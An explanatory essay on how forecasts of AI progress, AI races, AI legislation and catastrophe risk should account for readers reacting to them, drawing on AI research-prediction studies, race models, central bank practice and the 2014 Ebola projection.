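In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two competing ideas had done better on most of a paper's benchmarks. They took the pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of getting round a chatbot's safety training. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, let it search older papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than the model's training data. It picked the winner 77% of the time. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 and the other leading models of the time did little better than chance.

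The researchers also gave 45 pairs about language models to 25 experts, five for each topic. The experts' majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs and the system on 64.4%. That's a difference of seven pairs, so the size of the system's lead is uncertain. Picking the best expert on each topic after the fact raised the human score to 60%.

The system was 63.6% accurate on ideas from 35 unpublished projects, which is a small sample. This figure is still a better guide than 77% to how the system would do inside a laboratory, where researchers choose among unpublished ideas.

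In October 2026, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested five much newer models and asked them to predict the size of each effect (*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, 2026). AI models proposed and implemented 288 changes to programs for eight past machine-learning competitions, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. The five models saw each idea and its code and predicted the new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of ideas, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they shared about half their variation with the actual results. Under a simple statistical model, the idea it ranks highest should deliver about 70% of the gain from the best idea available, with both gains measured from the average idea. The same calculation gives 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 36% for Kimi K3.

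Bansal and colleagues also concluded that every model underestimates large effects. When a change was twice the typical size, Opus 5.5 predicted one about 1.2 times the typical size. But any forecaster who can't fully tell good ideas from bad ones should underestimate large effects. With an R² of 0.49, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's predictions would rise by only 0.49 for each unit of actual change, while Opus 5.5's rose by 0.61. Anyone using its predictions should therefore shrink them by about a fifth rather than scale them up.

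Neither study measured a speed-up, but Cotra's model gives a rough idea of how much prediction could contribute. Suppose a predictor weeds out enough bad experiments to make each unit of experimental computing power twice as productive. If labour and computing power matter equally, algorithms then improve √2 ≈ 1.41 times as fast. Cotra's figures are consistent with algorithms supplying between half and two-thirds of all progress, so overall progress would be 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. To reach the 1.6 in the worked example, the predictor would have to make experiments roughly 3.6 to 4.8 times as productive. Choosing experiments better seems unlikely to achieve that alone, since researchers already choose with some skill. A predictor that also answers questions about design and theory could contribute more.

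### How the AI Futures Project turns a speed-up into dates

The AI Futures Project publishes the best-known timeline forecasts that explicitly model AI's effect on AI research. Its main milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI for a team of the world's best. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's report and calculate that AI has sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

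They then use several methods to get a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of a capability index | July or December 2027 |
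| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

Research taste is skill at judging which research to do, so it's the part of this model where a predictor of experiments would help. The straight-line method assumes that progress stays at its recent pace. The full model adds a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner. That loop is one reason the full model gives an earlier date.

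The last method simulates many possible futures under different assumptions and discards those in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 doesn't match the estimate of 1.7. This is conditioning, since it also changes what the forecasters believe about the causes of the speed-up. The right way to forecast a date without AI's help is to keep the futures that match 1.7, set the speed-up to 1 from today onwards in each, and see when automation arrives. Keeping only the futures with no speed-up would mostly leave those in which AI is bad at research, repeating the mistake that turned 62% into 19% in the earlier example.

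All of the group's forecasts also assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but in the same post Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If the post helps bring about such a slowdown, its dates will be too early, as in the worked example, where 2.5 years became 2.7.

### Recent trends already contain AI's help

Extending a trend and leaving the predictor out of the model doesn't give a removed date, because the trend data already include the effects of the predictor's help.

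Suppose an index of AI progress rose 10 points a year before the predictor came out and has risen 16 a year since, and full automation requires another 40 points. Extending the recent trend puts automation 40 / 16 = 2.5 years away. This estimate already includes the predictor's effect, even if the forecaster never considered it. A forecaster who mistakes the recent trend for the pace without the predictor, and multiplies it by 1.6 to add the predictor's effect, counts that effect twice and gets 1.6 years. A forecaster who averages three years at the old pace and one at the new gets 11.5 points a year, which puts automation 3.5 years away. That is too late with the predictor and too early without it, since automation would take 4 years at the old pace.

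The AI Futures Project's original model estimated the date of full coding automation from METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. Developers build new models with the help of older ones, so any trend in such measurements includes some help from AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, one of the project's forecasters had moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

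By August, the group preferred a method that extrapolates AI's help with coding directly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, take the factor by which AI speeds up coding, subtract 1, and estimate how long the result takes to double. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and the doubling time is six months, they'll be 2 times as fast in six months and 3 times as fast in a year. Without AI's help, the factor is 1 and the result is zero, which can't be extrapolated.

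Using only data from before the predictor came out is better, but other things have changed since then. METR compared recent progress with a baseline from March 2024 to October 2025 and had to consider whether faster growth in computing power explained the difference. Its staff were confident that it didn't, but thought that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The baseline also includes some effect from AI, because programmers were already using AI tools in 2024. To remove the predictor's effect, a forecaster has to estimate separately how much it sped up progress, then divide the recent pace by that factor.

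### How well models forecast AI progress

A forecast from a system that is bad at forecasting research will be unreliable even if the removal is perfectly worded. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test, CUSP, from 4,760 scientific advances in eight disciplines, published between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six models about advances that came after each model's training data ended.

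GPT-5.4 picked the right technical route to an advance from four options 79% of the time. No model scored above 53% when asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. The models also predicted dates for advances that were too late. The average error was 9.5 months for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36 for the older GPT-4o.

Part of this lateness probably comes from the design of the test, which includes only advances that had appeared by March 2026 and leaves out those that people expected by then but that still haven't arrived. The models are also older than today's best, and the results cover all of science rather than AI alone. Still, the 9.5-month error is larger than the five-month error from removing the predictor in the worked example. Both errors make the date too late, so they add up.

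*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that covers machine learning specifically. It gave models the recent papers on one of 52 topics and asked for five ideas that researchers would take up in roughly the next three months. Another model judged whether later papers matched. When GPT-4.1 worked from a one-paragraph summary of the field, at least one of its five ideas matched a later paper 76% of the time, compared with 49% when it read recent abstracts directly. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 95% from a summary. Its ideas were broader, which makes them easier to match, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of its lead this explained. Scores also changed with the choice of judge. Anyone who asks a predictor about AI progress should therefore define a precise milestone first, because a vague forecast may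 come true only because it is vague.

Human experts have made errors of a similar size, in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the numerical forecasts in their own scenario and found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. By November, the same group found that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. One forecaster, who in August gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027. A removal error of 16 months matters even compared with revisions this large, though an error of a few weeks hardly does.

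### What a removed date is still good for

The gap between two dates measures what the predictor contributes, even though a removed date is a poor guide to when AI research will be automated. In the worked example, this predictor brings automation forward by 0.64 years (nearly eight months), and the whole class by 1.5 years. Someone deciding whether to switch off the system or restrict the whole class needs these differences more than the dates themselves.

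The differences between forecast dates can also be more reliable than the dates themselves. Suppose the forecaster thinks four years of work remain when the true figure is five. The forecast should have been 3.1 years instead of 2.5 with the predictor, and 3.9 years instead of 3.1 with only the rival's tool. Both forecasts are at least seven months too early, but the gap between them changes by only about one month because most of the error cancels out. The error cancels this way only if the same forecaster produces both dates from the same assumptions.

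A mistake about the speed-up doesn't cancel out. If the predictor raises the pace 1.5 times instead of 1.6, its contribution falls from nearly eight months to under six. The speed-up is therefore worth measuring directly, for example by giving randomly chosen research teams access to the predictor for a few months and comparing their progress with other teams'. Such a trial would miss effects that spread between teams, but it wouldn't depend on staff guessing how much faster they work.

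Removed dates also help track the rest of the field. If an organisation asks the same question every quarter, with the same removal and start date, any shift in the answer must come from new evidence about other developers' progress or from a change in the forecaster, not from the predictor's own publicity or a change in how much it helps.

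## Forecast a race or a law when the people involved read the forecast

When we leave a predictor out of a timeline forecast, most of the error can come from omitting its help with research. In forecasts of races and laws, the error comes mainly from readers who try to change an outcome they have a stake in.

### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how knowledge about rivals affects a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

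A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

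The choice depends on what the teams know (no safety level can exceed 1):

- With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If there are n teams, they all choose s = µ/(en).
- With private information, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). Weaker teams therefore take more risk.
- With public information, everyone knows every team's capability. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

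Putting numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Maximum capability µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team in that position might be about to win anyway, and cutting corners would put that win at risk. If it learns that it's weak, it has less to lose by cutting corners.

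Whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on µ, the level of enmity and the number of teams. With private information, the winner takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. With public information, the winner takes big risks whenever another team is close behind, which is more common. Raising µ from 2 to 4 therefore cuts the risk to a quarter with private information, but only to about half with public information. With less enmity and a low µ, as in the third row, public information is safer. With five teams, the race is so dangerous to begin with that information makes little difference.

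In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers had almost no information, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. A good predictor would change that even if its forecasts never covered rivals. If each laboratory asks the predictor whether its own approach will work, each learns its own capability, and the risk in the top row rises from 0% to 33%.

### What a removed answer misses

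Suppose there are two teams, as in the top row, and the leader's capability is 1.5. Each team knows only its own capability and chooses a safety level of half that, so the leader chooses 0.75. If we ask the predictor for the chance of disaster with its answer removed, it correctly gives 25%, whether the rival's capability is 1.3 or 0.5, because the leader doesn't know the rival's capability and chooses the same safety level either way.

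Now suppose the predictor reveals how far apart the teams are. The chance of disaster depends on who hears:

| Who hears | Rival at 1.3 | Rival at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the removed answer) | 25% | 25% |
| Only the leader | 15% | 0% |
| Only the rival | 45%, and the rival wins | 25% |
| Both | 80% | 0% |

If both teams hear that the gap is only 0.2, the leader's safety level drops to 0.2, whereas with a known gap of 1 the leader can be completely safe. The two middle rows extend the model to cases where only one team has the information, assuming that the other suspects nothing. If only the leader knows that its rival is at 1.3, it can work out that the rival will score 0.65, so it raises its own safety to almost 0.85 and still wins. If only the rival knows about the leader, it can work out that it has to beat 0.75, so it cuts its safety from 0.65 to just under 0.55 and wins.

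The removed answer can thus be 55 points too low, 25 points too high or exactly right. It is better at predicting the winner, since the more capable team wins whenever both teams have the same information, but it predicts the margin badly. With the rival at 1.3, the scores would be 0.75 and 0.65 if nobody heard the forecast. If both teams hear it, both scores rise to 1.3 and the leader stays only just ahead.

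Someone asking about a race should therefore ask separately who will win, by how much, and how carefully. They should trust the removed answer most on the first question. They should also say who will hear the answer, because a forecast sold to one laboratory needs a different correction from one posted on a public website, even if the number is the same.

### When information calms a race

In the 2013 model, the tiniest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and a state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

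1 / (1 + exp(−m d)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A competitor with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

This affects whether public information is more dangerous than private information. In the plotted case, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, it is more dangerous only when m is above about 6. Public information makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but makes them cut corners if they learn they are close. When luck matters more, cutting corners gains less, and states that know they are close quickly become more careful, while states that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information at every value of m.

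The danger of publishing a race forecast depends partly on how predictable the research is. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the US to forecast accurately how much longer a bomb would take, and it was spending heavily and working in secret. Researchers who use a predictor to learn which experiments will work could narrow the uncertainty in AI research in the same way. The predictor would then make the race more decisive as well as revealing who is ahead, and self-removal leaves out both effects.

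Their other historical cases show that both accurate information and false beliefs can drive a race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the US learned that it was narrowly behind, gave its delayed satellite programme priority again and launched a satellite four months later. The missile race of the same years began with a false belief. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force estimated that they could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. By 1961, when the Americans discovered the mistake, the US had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

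Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the US might have taken a less risky course if the Soviets had backed up their claims, because the US would then have known it was far behind. The Soviets had too few missiles to do that. The US learned the truth in 1961 but continued its build-up, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles. An accurate forecast may have to arrive before a government has committed money and reputations to racing. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

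A wide gap isn't always reassuring either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a similar race, in which a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up if the rivalry is moderate or the state isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in the same model, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high. They also found that the race is more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. That probably describes AI better than a model in which only the winner can cause one, since a developer in second place still builds and releases systems.

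### A bill that no forecast gets right

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would make AI developers report serious incidents. If nobody sees a forecast, the bill has a 60% chance of passing. If the predictor announces 50% or less, supporters mobilise and the chance becomes 90%. If it announces more than 50%, they relax and the chance becomes 20%. The reaction function is

g(p) = 90% if p ≤ 50%, and 20% if p > 50%.

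The removed answer is 60%. Announcing it makes the true probability 20%, so the error is −40 points. If the predictor anticipates this and announces 20%, supporters panic and the chance becomes 90%. If it announces 90%, they relax and the chance is 20% again. Only 20% and 90% can ever be true, and announcing either one produces the other, so no single number comes true. The least inaccurate announcement is just above 50%, which is still about 30 points too high. (If supporters reacted gradually instead of all at once, there would be a self-consistent answer.)

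The 60% is still useful to some people, such as a developer deciding whether to build a reporting system early, provided the developer keeps the forecast private and doesn't lobby. A newspaper can't print it as the bill's chance of passing.

The 60% is the bill's chance of passing if its supporters act as though they hadn't heard the forecast. They relax because they take it to mean that the bill will probably pass whatever they do. If the forecast included the words "this assumes that supporters keep campaigning as they are now", some of them would keep campaigning. Others would still leave the work to their allies, so stating the assumption would reduce the error but not remove it.

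A real bill also has opponents, who read the same forecast and may fight hardest when it is high. If they are as well organised as the supporters, the two reactions could roughly cancel out and leave the chance near 60%. Before correcting a forecast about a law, we need to know which side reads forecasts and which side could work harder, not just how many people saw the number.

### When the authority steers by the forecast

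The people reacting to a forecast may include the authority that commissioned it. Economists have studied this problem for central banks, which set short-term interest rates to keep inflation near a target. In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) examined the idea that a central bank should adjust its policy until private forecasters expect inflation to be on target. They showed that following this rule strictly is typically inconsistent with a rational expectations equilibrium, in which everyone's forecasts are right on average given how everyone behaves.

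Their model is dynamic, with prices that adjust slowly, but a much simpler example shows the circularity. Suppose a shock would push inflation u points above a 2% target, and only private forecasters can see it coming. The bank sees only their forecast. For every point by which the forecast exceeds 2%, the bank brings inflation down by k points. The forecasters know this, so their forecast exceeds 2% by only

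u / (1 + k).

A 2-point shock raises the forecast by 1 point if k = 1, but by only 0.2 points if k = 9. The more strongly the bank reacts, the less one can learn about the shock from the forecast. If the bank reacted so strongly that the forecast always stayed at 2%, it would have nothing to react to, so it would leave the shock alone and the 2% forecast would be wrong. Policies close to this extreme are also fragile. With k = 9, a forecasting error of 0.1 points moves inflation by 0.9 points.

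Bernanke and Woodford also found that economies with more general forecast-based rules are particularly prone to indeterminacy, where more than one outcome is consistent with everybody's expectations. They concluded that private forecasts may hold useful information, but that a central bank ultimately needs its own structural model, an explicit account of how the economy works. In a passage that Woolsey (2011) quotes, they approve of policy that keeps private forecasts equal to the target, provided the bank doesn't make following those forecasts its rule.

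An AI regulator could face the same problem. Suppose it sends inspectors whenever the predictor forecasts that fewer than 80% of developers will comply with a reporting rule. Without inspectors 60% comply, and with them 95% do. A forecast of 60% would be wrong because the regulator would send inspectors and 95% would comply. A forecast of 95% would also be wrong, because the regulator would send none and only 60% would comply.

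This regulator needs the removed answer, which is that 60% of developers will comply if the regulator doesn't act on the forecast. That answer shows that inspections are necessary, and it still does after the inspectors have gone out. But the regulator shouldn't publish the 60% as a prediction of what developers will do, or count the forecast as a failure when 95% comply.

### How central banks forecast around their own decisions

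To forecast inflation, a central bank has to assume something about the interest rates it will set. Banks have used three assumptions, and each has a counterpart for a predictor.

The simplest assumption is that the interest rate stays where it is. The Bank of England used this assumption from its first *Inflation Report* in 1992 until May 2004, according to *The interest rate conditioning assumption* (2015). It comes close to self-removal, because the resulting forecast describes what happens if the bank doesn't respond to it.

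Another option is to assume that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect. Witmer and Jain (2026), in *Communicating the Future Direction of Policy*, list the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Reserve Bank of Australia as currently doing this. The central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand instead publish some information about a path that their own forecasts generate, which comes closest to a self-consistent answer. The US Federal Reserve publishes each policymaker's anonymous view of future rates, and the central banks of Canada and Japan don't reveal the path behind their forecasts.

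If the Bank of England forecasts inflation below 2% assuming that interest rates follow the market's expected path, readers infer that it plans to set lower rates than markets expect. Market expectations then change, and the forecast is out of date. Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, calls this "a convoluted fixed-point problem" in the speech *Central reservations*.

In theory, a central bank's forecasts should be most accurate when they assume the bank's own expected interest rate path and least accurate when they assume a constant rate. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2013) tested this in *The empirical (ir)relevance of the interest rate assumption for central bank forecasts*, using the central banks of the UK and Brazil, which both published forecasts assuming constant rates and forecasts assuming market rates. For the UK, they also constructed approximate forecasts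 that assumed the bank's own expected path. They found hardly any significant differences in accuracy in forecasts of interest rates, inflation or growth.

One likely reason is that other errors are much larger. Taylor reports that the Bank of England's own evaluation traced much of its worst recent miss, for inflation in late 2022, to energy prices and other global factors. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate relative to common benchmarks despite such misses. But the assumption about rates can matter when markets expect a path for rates far from the one the bank intends. Taylor argues that such a gap existed in the UK from 2024 and helps explain why a year of forecasts all missed in the same direction.

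Publishing the bank's own path still leaves some problems. Witmer and Jain found that the Bank of Canada's internal rate projections had little predictive power beyond one or two quarters. They worry that the public would pay too much attention to a published path or mistake it for a promise. Financial markets do seem to treat such paths with some caution. In *Quantitative forward guidance through interest rate projections*, Hofmann and Xia (2021) studied four central banks that publish projections. They found that when a projected path differs from what markets expected, market expectations move towards it but close only part of the gap. Nobody has yet measured how people react to a predictor's forecasts of AI.

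### What Bernanke recommended

After the large forecasting errors of the early 2020s, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, to review its methods. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank's accuracy had worsened about as much as other central banks'. The most serious problem was outdated software and models, and he recommended fixing those first.

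Several of his 12 recommendations concern forecasts that rest on assumptions the forecaster doesn't believe. He advised the Bank to:

- give less prominence to the central forecast based on the market's path
- warn readers clearly whenever its committee disagrees with the assumptions
- publish selected alternative scenarios beside the central forecast, including ones that compare different policies
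- use scenarios to work out how much of a past error came from the assumptions and how much from the model or from judgement.

He also warned against quietly adjusting the forecast to offset an assumption the committee disagrees with, because this misleads readers about what the committee expects. A predictor's operator could make the same mistake by moving a removed answer towards the actual-world answer without saying so. The result would be neither of the two answers, and nobody could check it.

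Bernanke left open whether the Bank should publish its own interest rate path. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of his recommendations. In April 2026, with the outlook unusually uncertain, it went further than he had suggested by publishing three scenarios and no central forecast. Taylor objects that scenarios can't replace a view of what is most likely, since they lack a baseline set of probabilities. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) contains both a central projection and scenarios.

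Some evidence suggests that readers can understand a clearly stated condition on a forecast. Witmer and Jain describe how Sweden's central bank published a high-inflation scenario in April 2022, with a matching interest rate path and a warning that its real response might differ. Inflation rose roughly as in the scenario, but the bank chose a different path, and markets hardly reacted. Those readers were mostly professionals, however, and during the pandemic some observers took the Bank of Canada's conditional commitment to low rates as unconditional.

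### How far the comparison with AI regulation goes

The three assumptions are easy to apply to AI. A forecast of AI safety spending, for example, can assume that the law stays as it is, changes as outsiders expect, or changes as the government plans. These assumptions can give very different figures, so the forecaster should always say which one the forecast uses. Bernanke's advice to flag unrealistic assumptions and show alternatives also applies.

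The reassuring result about accuracy doesn't carry over to laws. A central bank usually moves one interest rate in small steps, and inflation responds slowly, so a wrong assumption about the next few steps may do little harm to a forecast. But a law either passes or fails, and a forecast that assumes the wrong outcome can be wrong about everything that follows. All-or-nothing outcomes also make sharp reactions like the one in the 60% example more likely.

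A central bank also controls the interest rate it forecasts, so it can follow the path it publishes. A predictor can't make a legislature do what it forecast, and we wouldn't want it to try. Most people who study an interest rate forecast are trying to anticipate the bank, whereas many who study a forecast about an AI bill want to prove it wrong.

Economists can estimate how markets respond to central banks' rate decisions because there are several a year and decades of records. Major AI laws are rare and differ from one another, so a forecaster can't learn from previous laws how people will react to a forecast about the first law of its kind. The forecaster has to judge who will read the forecast and what they could do.

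### Who has acted on forecasts of AI

To show that a forecast influenced an outcome, we'd need to know that a decision-maker read it, that it changed their decision, and that the decision changed what happened. Public evidence about AI forecasts mostly shows only that decision-makers read them.

The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Much of its plot is a race between a leading American developer and a Chinese one. In an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat later that spring, US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause either.

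Some critics argue that the scenario backfired, because officials took it as a warning about losing to China instead of about unsafe AI. Others reply that American officials had been treating China as the main competitor for over a decade, and that a vice president who doesn't dismiss a pause has understood the danger. We can't tell from the interview what the scenario changed, because we'd also need to know what Vance would have said without reading it, which is itself a removed answer.

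The scenario's writers anticipated part of this problem. They write in a footnote that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, that they are "emphatically" not doing so, and that they hope the events they describe don't happen. Critics answer that readers took the scenario as a recommendation anyway. One complaint is that its safer ending, in which the government shuts down the leading developer's American rivals and gives that developer most of their computing power, reads like a business plan for OpenAI. Although the footnote is good evidence of what the writers wanted, a reaction function depends on how readers respond.

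Anthropic is a different case because it competes in the race it forecasts. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its definition included matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the submission and describes Anthropic as the only AI company known to have an official timeline. The date first appeared in an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, before the company included it in its formal policy advice. We don't know whether it changed what the government did.

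In late 2025, before METR measured the faster progress of 2026, an author at Redwood Research gave Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance of coming true, mainly because existing trends pointed to a later date. But a developer's date can affect a race even if it turns out to be wrong. Like a central bank publishing the interest rates it expects to set, a developer that publishes a date reveals something about its plans. Rivals may hurry because they believe it, and officials may take the developer's policy requests more seriously. Anyone estimating these effects also has to account for the date being evidence about AI progress, since Anthropic can see its own unreleased systems and outsiders can't.

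| Case | What we know | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | The US vice president said he had read it | That it made him more or less willing to support a pause |
| Anthropic's date | The company used it in formal advice to the US government | That it changed government policy or a rival's plans |
| US estimates of Soviet missiles | The US believed it was behind and built missiles quickly | That an accurate estimate would have prevented the build-up |

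Vance's remark is a good reason to count senior officials among the likely readers of a prominent AI forecast, but it doesn't show how much such a forecast would move a vote. The practical course is to assume several different reactions to the forecast and check whether any of them changes the decision. Suppose a developer will prepare for a bill if its chance of passing is above 40%, and the removed answer is 60%. If publicity could plausibly move the chance by 10 points either way, it would stay above 40%, so the developer should prepare. If publicity could move it by 40 points, as in the example of the relaxed supporters, the removed answer isn't enough to decide on.

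## Read a catastrophe forecast that assumes no warning was given

If we ask a predictor how likely an AI catastrophe is by 2035, and have it assume that nobody reads the answer, it estimates the risk in a world without this one warning. Scientists and other forecasters still publish warnings in that world, and governments still react to them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the removed answer is 20%, and publishing it has a 30% chance of leading governments to adopt rules that cut the risk to 8%. The actual-world answer is 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 20% = 16.4%, so the removed answer overstates the risk by 3.6 percentage points. The error is large only if people are likely to heed the warning and can greatly reduce the danger. It is small if a dozen respected forecasters have already published similar numbers, because one more won't change many minds.

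A removed answer can also understate the risk. Suppose it is 2%, and publishing it might reassure developers. If there is an even chance that they cut back on testing and double the risk to 4%, the actual-world answer is 3%, which is 50% higher than the removed answer.

A catastrophe forecast that assumes the whole predictor and its tools are absent can also be too high or too low. Suppose using the predictor to screen other AI systems lowers the risk by 5 points, but using it to help laboratories build stronger systems before anyone can control them raises the risk by 8. The forecast would then be 3 points too low, even before anyone reacted to a forecast.

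### The Ebola projection of 2014

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a well-known forecast of this kind in September 2014, while Ebola was spreading in West Africa. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) presented a spreadsheet model that followed patients day by day through incubation, infectiousness and recovery or death. In the model, patients in treatment units or safely isolated at home infected fewer people than other patients did. The researchers fitted the model to cases reported up to late August, when the total for Liberia and Sierra Leone was doubling about every 20 days.

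Extending that trend to 20 January 2015 gave 550,000 cases in the two countries. But experts estimated that about 2.5 times as many hospital beds were in use as the model implied, which suggested that many cases were going unreported. Correcting for this by multiplying by 2.5 gave the famous figure of 1.4 million.

Both figures assumed no additional interventions and no changes in community behavior, such as safer burials. The same report projected that if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or safely isolated by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January. Each 30-day delay in starting the response would roughly triple the number of daily cases at the peak. Governments had just promised help, and Meltzer and colleagues wrote that as it arrived, the higher projections would "become very unlikely".

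The epidemic turned out far smaller than forecast. Akst's *Study* reports 25,178 cases in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone by 1 April 2015, and the final count was about 28,600.

Comparing 1.4 million with 28,600 is misleading because the first figure includes unreported cases, while the second counts only reported cases but includes Guinea and everything after January. Risk and Resilience Hub says the projection was more than 65 times too high, but this compares 1.4 million with the roughly 21,000 cases reported by January. The projection of 550,000 reported cases was about 26 times too high, or slightly more without Guinea.

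### Did the projection fail?

In November 2014, the journalist Declan Butler wrote in *Nature* that field data contradicted the published Ebola models. Caitlin Rivers and 23 co-authors replied that he had misrepresented what epidemic models are for, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Op-ed* (2014). Meltzer gave a similar defence in Popular Science's *Why The Ebola Epidemic Is (So Far) Less Devastating Than Scientists Predicted*: "We knew, or we very much hoped that we would be wrong."

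The warning probably did some good. The Economist's *Predictions with a purpose* quotes Neil Ferguson, a member of the World Health Organization's Ebola response team, who said that one purpose of the grim projections was "to wake up the world". Resources then poured in. But several other things also kept the count below 550,000:

- Governments had promised some of the help before CDC published its projection.
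- Communities changed their behaviour, and the Economist reports that experts credit safer burials with helping to check the outbreak.
- Ebola spread in local clusters, which a model that treats a whole country as one community can't capture.
- Small changes in growth add up over four months. Starting from 8,000 cases on 30 September, doubling every 20 days gives about 390,000 by 20 January, but doubling every 30 days gives only about 106,000.

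The forecast of 1.4 million cases also depended on the correction for unreported cases, which the Economist says now looks far too pessimistic. With the same correction, the model predicted 21,000 cases by the end of September, and Columbia Journalism Review notes that the real number was nowhere near that. This early miss supports the Economist's view, because CDC had published its warning only days earlier, too late for the warning to explain the miss.

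Nobody knows how much of the gap was due to the warning, so the Ebola case doesn't show that a warning can cut a risk 26-fold. The low count neither refutes nor confirms the projection, because the projection's condition never held. Peter Piot, a co-discoverer of the virus, made a better objection at the time, recorded in the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Expert reaction to Centers for Disease Control (CDC) estimate* (2014). He said we shouldn't assume that our efforts would have no effect, and that the figure was "not a useful estimate". The projection was a poor guide to how many people would fall ill, but comparing it with the 70% scenario was useful to anyone deciding whether to build treatment units.

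CDC's forecast left out every further response to Ebola, which is much more than a predictor leaves out under self-removal. A predictor told that nobody would read its answer would still have counted the promised help and the communities' own precautions, so it would have forecast well below 550,000 cases. Someone who hears that an AI forecast "assumes no warning" should find out whether it leaves out every further response or only the responses to the forecast itself.

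CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) stated the condition at the start of the sentence that gave the projection, but the *Wall Street Journal* still left it out of the title of its video, "Stopping Ebola from Striking 1.4 Million People". Columbia Journalism Review criticised the video for all but assuming the worst case.

### What philosophers mean by a self-defeating forecast

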